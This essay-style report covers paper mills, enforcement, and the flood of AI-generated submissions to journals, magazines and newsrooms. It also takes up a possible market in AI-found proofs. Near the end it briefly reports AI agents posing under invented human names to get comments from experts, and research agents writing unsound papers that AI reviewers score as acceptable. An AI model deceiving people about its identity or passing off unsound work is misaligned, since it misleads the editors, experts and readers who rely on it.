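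These penalties probably outweigh the value of a promotion, which a retraction alone may not. Officials also consult the science ministry's database of serious offenders when they award grants and prizes, so an offence recorded there is harder to overlook than a retraction.

But a doctor deciding whether to buy a paper also considers the chance of getting caught. Twelve cases are few next to the thousand articles under investigation at *Bioengineered* alone, and the Dalian penalty came nine years after publication.

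At least one case on each list concerns a paper that no journal had published, so nobody could have found it by reading the literature. The commission says that other government departments passed on the leads, which may have come from a mill's records. If so, one raid on a seller could identify more buyers than years of work on PubPeer. Sabel similarly identified 98 papers from the Guangzhou company's reference list.

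Outside China, calls to prosecute sellers are more common than evidence of prosecutions. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) proposed replacing the term "paper mill" with "criminal science publishing gangs". Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, calls the trade "literally organized crime" in *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* (Sami, 2026). The trade is organised, but whether it is illegal depends on the country. In *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* (2026), Bernard, who edits the journal *eNeuro*, calls for laws that define and penalise mills, which suggests that many countries lack them.

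Prosecutors would face practical obstacles too. The buyer is a willing customer, so won't complain, and the contract may list only "publishing services". The seller, the buyer and the journal are often in three different countries. China's vice minister of science said that the authorities punish companies, websites and online shops that sell papers, but he didn't say how many.

### United2Act

In 2023 COPE and the publishers' association STM set up United2Act, a coalition that brings publishers together with universities, funders and researchers. Its members signed a statement on five areas of work, including education, research on mills and faster correction of the literature. Hinchliffe, who co-chairs the coalition, reports in *Adopting a united front against paper mills* that the first phase produced a training kit for editors, an agreed set of terms, and recommendations on retraction.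 A second phase, from 2025 to 2027, is meant to get organisations to use them.

These are outputs, and the coalition has yet to report any effect on the number of mill papers. Funders and research institutions have the most influence over demand for these papers, but Hinchliffe acknowledges that they had too little part in the first phase. One of the three new working groups exists to recruit funders. Until they join, most of the coalition's members can reject bought papers but can't change the incentives that lead researchers to buy them.

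On her blog, deevybee (2024), Bishop wrote that the coalition seemed to overlook effective measures, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was timidity, poor understanding or deliberate delay by those with money at stake. She would start by scrutinizing more closely who becomes an editor. The record of the 45 flagged editors at *PLOS ONE* supports this. Journals can also select editors carefully without the agreement of any university or government.

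### Punishment or different careers

People who favour punishment argue that buying from a paper mill carries little risk because buyers are rarely caught. In *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to Richardson and colleagues, Singer (2025) notes that the cost of producing a fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. He wants publishers to use the same kind of technology to detect fraud, for example by finding implausible links between authors and editors.

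*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* describes a mathematical model in which diligent, careless and unethical researchers compete for funding by publishing. With the values chosen for the model, the unethical group's funding starts to shrink only when the detection rate exceeds about 77%, which is three times the share of mill papers that journals retract.

The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a researcher may buy several papers and needs to be caught only once. If each of five papers had an independent 25% chance of retraction, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. But retractions come in batches, so the chances aren't independent, and five papers from the same mill may all survive. The 77% threshold also depends on the model's assumptions about how researchers publish and win grants, so it isn't a target for any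 real journal.

In the same model, more funding reduces cheating, because researchers need fewer papers for each grant. This result is closer to the view of those who want to change career incentives. Richardson thinks that journals and indexes punish too rarely to deter anybody, and urges people to press politicians to end "hyper-competition in science". His co-author Luis Amaral told Retraction Watch that national academies would have to agree on new standards and push funders and employers to adopt them.

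Supporters of reform tend to overlook its drawbacks. A committee that can't count papers has to read them, which takes time and expertise, and a candidate with powerful friends may do better under private judgement than under a public count. Counting became popular partly because it looks impartial. Reform is easier for hospitals, which could stop requiring research from doctors employed to treat patients and judge them on that work instead.

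Most people can support both incentive reform and enforcement. Bernard helped to draft the Stockholm Declaration of 2025, which calls for judging researchers on quality and for laws against mills. But combining the two approaches can backfire. India's national university ranking has announced penalties for universities with many retractions, which gives universities a reason to discourage bought papers but also to fight every retraction.

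The evidence is better for measures against supply, such as Frontiers' submission rule and the Hindawi retractions, but it doesn't show that fewer people are buying papers, because authors can go to another journal. Only a change in what employers reward would remove the reason to buy a paper, whatever the journal, and that measure has the least evidence on whether it works.

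## How far AI-assisted operations can scale

As long as employers reward bought papers, the number of these papers depends largely on how many the sellers can produce and get published. In the best-known measurement of this growth, Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. The number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years, and the number with comments on PubPeer doubled every 3.6 years.

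The College Fix's *Rise of paper mills* gives the measured years as 2016 to 2020. Richardson and colleagues merged lists that specialists had compiled, typically by searching for similarities between supposedly unrelated papers. They added papers with tortured phrases that the Problematic Paper Screener had found by March 2024. The merged list has 32,786 papers.

If both rates held for five years, the number of suspected papers would grow by a factor of 2^(5 ÷ 1.5), or about 10, and the number of all papers by 2^(5 ÷ 15), or about 1.26, so the suspected share would grow eightfold. The team extended both trends to 2030, when the share would be 64 times as high as in 2020.

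### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

Growth at that rate can't last long. Sabel and colleagues estimated that 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023, about 107,800, were fake. If that share grew eightfold every five years, it would reach 46% in 2028 and pass 100% around 2030. Their estimate may be too high, but starting from a lower share would delay that point by only a few years.

Mills would also need enough customers. With six paid author places on each paper, they would have to sell about 650,000 places a year to fill 107,800 papers, and about 6.5 million to fill ten times as many.

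The trend is based only on mill papers that specialists have found. According to The New York Times (2025), Richardson's team estimated that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as the known ones. If specialists had found 1% of the mill papers from one year and 2% of those from a later year, the count would have doubled without any growth in fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort can produce a false trend, and that fraud on this scale may always have existed unnoticed.

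The estimate of hidden papers is very uncertain. A hundred times 32,786 is about 3.3 million, but the cancer-screening study cites an estimate of 400,000 suspected papers over twenty years, about an eighth as many.

Using tortured phrases to identify suspect papers could bias the trend in either direction. Part of the measured growth may reflect the popularity of paraphrasing software, and a list that relies on these phrases will miss papers that a chatbot reworded.

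The cancer classifier that Scancar and colleagues built provides a partial check, because it doesn't depend on volunteers noticing each paper. The share it flagged rose from about 1% to more than 15% over two decades, doubling about every five years, compared with every 20 months for the suspected share in Richardson and colleagues' data. Some of the early 1% were probably false positives, so the true share may have grown faster. But growth in the flagged share flattened after 2022.

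The 1.5-year doubling time predates ChatGPT, so it can't show the effect of language models. More recent figures show fast growth, though not necessarily in fraud. The number of papers on the nine health datasets tripled between 2022 and 2025, doubling about every 1.9 years, but many of those papers are honest work. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system he manages, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. At 33% a year, submissions would double in less than two and a half years.

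Dahl found the fastest growth at the smallest journals. Submissions grew 81% at journals that received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that received over 1,500. He notes that low-effort AI submissions would produce this pattern, but so would honest researchers finding new places to publish. Part of it may also be a statistical effect, since some journals had few submissions in 2025 only because it was a bad year and would have recovered anyway.

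### Four costs of a successful submission

Anyone who wants to profit from a false submission has to do four things. They have to produce the text and whatever supports it, such as data, figures or quotations. They need a name and background that the editor will believe, and they have to get the submission past the editor and any reviewers. They also have to collect the money, which for a mill includes finding customers.

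A language model saves more when writing makes up a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a mill spends $500 on writing a paper and $1,500 on everything else. Even if a model did the writing for free, the mill's costs would fall by only a quarter. Somebody sending a story to a magazine has almost nothing to do except write it, so cutting the writing time from 40 hours to ten minutes removes more than 99% of the work. That is probably one reason magazines were flooded with submissions within months of ChatGPT's release, while mills had already been publishing in bulk for years.

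| Cost | Science | Fiction | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Cut sharply, including much of the analysis of public data | Cut almost to nothing | Cut for pitches and drafts, but real interviews still take time |
| Identity | Never high, since buyers use their real names | Never high, since an email address is enough | Cut for biographies, CVs and photographs, but not for phone calls |
| Acceptance | Remains, whether the mill bribes an editor or tries many journals | Remains, though polished stories now sometimes sell | Remains, as editing can take weeks |
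| Payment | Remains, because the mill has to find buyers | Remains, but is small | Remains, because the payee needs an account |

*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account of the trade, describes how mills used to employ people with doctorates to format papers and now also have AI write them. It also reports that authorship of a paper costs more once a journal has accepted it. Customers therefore pay extra for acceptance, and the $3,000 bribes that editors have reported suggest that acceptance can cost a mill more than the manuscript.

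Singer's point that the cost of a fake is falling towards zero holds for manuscripts, but mills sell published papers. The best argument for his view is that cheap manuscripts can partly replace friendly editors. If honest journals accept one mill manuscript in 20, a mill that spends $500 on each will spend $10,000 per acceptance. At $5 each, it will spend $100. The mill would still lose months to peer review, and publishers that share their screening results could recognise it from its many rejected submissions.

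*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that research agents, AI systems that carry out a research project from idea to manuscript, can now write unsound papers that AI reviewers score highly enough to accept. The study did not test human reviewers, but the result matters because, according to Dahl, human reviewers are using AI to manage their workloads.

Dahl also describes a psychological barrier to hiring a mill. The customer has to find a seller, pay and know that they have crossed a line, whereas a researcher who has a chatbot write a draft can say that the ideas were their own. Dahl offers no data on how researchers see this, but it would explain how submissions could grow quickly even if the number of mills did not. Some mill customers may instead do the work themselves with a chatbot.

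In journalism, language models have made a false background much easier to assemble, but they help little when an editor insists on talking. Tom Zeller Jr. of *Undark* describes a case in the Columbia Journalism Review. The editors received a lucid pitch about a US military programme that drafted men with low IQ scores, but they could find no publishing record for the writer. She avoided a video meeting, and when she agreed to a voice call, she didn't know the material in her own pitch. She has placed articles elsewhere, so this obstacle exists only where an editor asks for a call.

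### The load on editors

An editor who receives generated work has to spend time on it even if none of it succeeds. Suppose that a share *s* of submissions is generated and the editor can't tell which ones without reading them. Only 1 − *s* of the submissions are genuine, so the average number of readings needed to find one genuine piece is

readings = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

At *Clarkesworld*'s 38% in February 2023, this comes to 1.6 readings. The table also shows the load if the editor can reject a generated piece in a tenth of the time a genuine one takes.

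| Share generated | Generated pieces per genuine one | Readings per genuine piece | Reading time per genuine piece, with quick rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 2.9 |

The last column counts the time for one genuine piece as 1. Quick rejection greatly reduces the load, and an editor who has already seen several stories about three scientists saving the Earth can reject the next one after a page. A polished generated story takes as long to read as a genuine one, so better models can increase the load even if the number of submissions stays the same.

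For generated stories to make up 95% of submissions, a magazine with 1,100 genuine stories a month would have to receive 20,900 generated ones, 31 times as many as at 38%. No magazine or newsroom in these cases has published a figure close to that. Editors report large numbers of pitches but rarely count them. The head of one desk at a British tabloid told City AM that "a blizzard" of AI pitches was arriving.

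Editors on Dahl's system rejected 1.69 manuscripts without review for each one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. Leaving aside manuscripts rejected after review, editors therefore handled about 2.7 manuscripts per acceptance in 2022 and 3.5 in 2025, an increase of 30%. Dahl uses rejections without review as a rough measure of quality, but editors who are short of reviewers may also have become stricter, which would raise the ratio even if manuscripts were no worse.

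The formula also requires deciding what counts as generated. The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* (2026) describes a journal whose editors used Pangram to score submissions on a scale from zero to one. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI involvement. If all of them counted as generated, *s* would be above 50%, but many presumably report real research by people who wanted help with their prose.

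Much of the load comes from real people working outside mills. Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that it was disheartening to see some of her colleagues submitting AI-written articles (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026). *Undark* gets unwanted machine-written text from journalists and academics with recognised names.

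For a large journal, 20% more submissions can mean hundreds of extra manuscripts a quarter. A small journal that went from 14 submissions to 25 would have only 11 more, but Dahl points out that small journals often rely on part-time editors and volunteers. They also need reviewers, whose response rates were already falling before the surge.

### What could join separate submitters into an industry

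A paper mill connects many customers to one producer. Most known cases of fraud against magazines and newsrooms involve people who seem to work alone, though several kinds of business could connect them.

Selling advice, such as the videos that recommended sending chatbot stories to magazines, is the best documented of these businesses, though nobody knows how many submissions it caused. The evidence for alert services comes from one customer, the Nairobi copywriter. Neither kind of business is known to take a share of the fee for a published piece.

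Several investigations have found ready-made identities. Futurism's *It's Called Marketing* (2026) reports on a Press Gazette investigation of four prolific financial journalists who appear not to exist. Their articles promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including *Forbes* and HuffPost. All four had links to the same publicity firm, though this doesn't prove that the firm invented them. Waugh's *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (July 2026) reports that publicists promoted three widely quoted experts who also appear not to exist.

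Political operations use similar methods. *Beyond Bots*, by the Nigerian journalism organisation CJID, describes an Al Jazeera investigation of a middleman who offered pre-written articles to local outlets that were short of money. The investigators found more than 15 false bylines with at least 200 articles, and most of the dealings took place on WhatsApp. This is the closest documented equivalent in journalism to a broker such as ARDA. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that OpenAI found another user generating articles for an invented expert with false credentials and books. Some of the user's prompts contained instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager, which suggests an organisation with staff.

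In all of these cases, somebody apparently wanted publicity or influence and didn't need the publication's fee. Nobody has documented a business that sells finished identities to freelancers who want to earn fees. The same methods would work for such a business, but it would have little income to share. *Clarkesworld* pays $700 for a 5,000-word story, so a seller who took 30% would get $210 for each of the few stories that sold, compared with about $3,500 for a mill paper. A fee-seeking industry would probably need much higher acceptance rates than generated fiction has had so far.

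AI agents could further reduce the seller's work by finding venues and writing to editors without help. Pachal (*The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, 2026) reports that at least four agents applied for a freelance job at his publication, The Media Copilot. They identified themselves as AI, so they deceived nobody. He asked one of them, Ash, for a 500-word guide, which arrived within a day and was good enough to publish after editing and a full fact-check. Pachal also reports that *Wired* traced three other agents to one human creator, and that many of the agents' pitches come through a single startup, iLands.

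Reporting proved much harder for the agents. One called Winnie sent 113 emails to 63 organisations and got no interviews and only one reply, from Pachal himself. The sample is small, though. Even if one organisation in 25 were willing to talk, there would be about an 8% chance that all 63 would refuse. An operator who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost might therefore still get interviews, while everyone else gets more unwanted email.

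Disclosure may also have hurt Winnie. Pachal cites 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which admitting to AI use consistently lowered trust. Operators therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and at least one apparently has. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* describes an outlet called Acutus that appears to use agents to collect comments from real experts. One expert received written questions from a supposed reporter, Michael Chen, who did not turn up in web searches.

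These cases show agents pitching and asking questions, but not a company running agents under human names to collect freelance fees. The person who claimed to have done that as Margaux Blanchard has not proved it. In science, Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* describes manuscripts submitted under invented names, which is odd because an invented author can't use a publication to get promoted. The essay suggests that somebody may be testing an AI program on journals, but notes that there is no proof.

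### When the paper is correct

Many checks for mill papers look for problems in the contents, such as a reused image or an impossible average. A mathematical proof found by AI could be correct, and the only false claim could be about who found it. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns mathematicians that companies could sell such proofs.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company trains one program to recognise important mathematical questions and has other programs try to answer them. Even if they solve only a small percentage, the company has publishable results. AI then writes the papers, and the company sells the authorship. It can filter out faulty proofs by having AI translate them into a form that a computer can check.

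Nobody has documented such a business. Dolores-Cuenca, a mathematician at Yonsei University in South Korea, raised the idea informally with specialists at two events, expecting to hear that it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years and couldn't think of a way for journals to detect it. AI systems have already solved open problems, including, he says, the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematical part of his scenario is therefore possible now, and the speculative part is that somebody will build the sales operation.

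A correct proof would also remove most of what mills pay to get a paper accepted, the main expense that language models have not eliminated. An honest editor could send the paper to honest reviewers, who would recommend it on its merits. Many mathematicians publish alone, so a mill could sell the whole paper to one buyer, leaving no suspicious list of co-authors. AI-text detectors would not help either, because the buyer can rewrite the text, as Dolores-Cuenca notes.

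Some related sales have already happened. Vijayalakshmi's stolen study was genuine research, and International Publisher claimed to sell places on good papers by established scientists. But people did the research in both cases, which limited the supply.

Whether a correct paper from a mill does harm depends partly on the field. A mill that tests 100 variables from a health survey and publishes only the significant associations misleads readers. In mathematics, a mill could sell only its successes without misleading anybody about the theorems, because failed attempts at a proof don't make a correct one any less true.

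Bernard argues that a statistically valid analysis from a mill isn't science, because no scientist behind it wondered about anything. But he also says there is no correct answer to what his journal should do with such submissions. His view is easier to defend for formulaic health papers, where nobody had a reason to choose the question, than for a theorem that other mathematicians need, because they can use the theorem whether or not its supposed author understands it.

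Bought proofs do harm because their buyers get credit for them, and Dolores-Cuenca points to hiring, promotion and grants. A university that appoints someone for a bought proof may get a colleague who can't produce another or teach the subject, and an honest candidate loses the job.

The market for correct proofs may be small. A mathematician has no reason to buy a proof from a mill if an ordinary AI subscription can produce it, though they could still falsely claim to have found it. A company that proved a famous conjecture would probably gain more by publishing under its own name than by selling the proof. The remaining market is for results that would help a buyer's career without being famous, and that take more computing or skill to find than the buyer has.

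Journals could ask authors to explain their proofs, but Dolores-Cuenca warns that a poor talk proves little, because the speaker may be nervous, new to the subject or speaking a second language. One reader of his letter wanted every proof to come with a computer-checked certificate and a YouTube video. Another thought employers should have longer discussions with young researchers instead of relying on publication lists.

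Employers can check more easily than journals whether someone understands a paper they claim to have written, because a hiring committee interviews only a few people and can spend an hour asking each of them why a proof works. Someone who bought a paper and studied it thoroughly might still pass, but would at least understand the mathematics.
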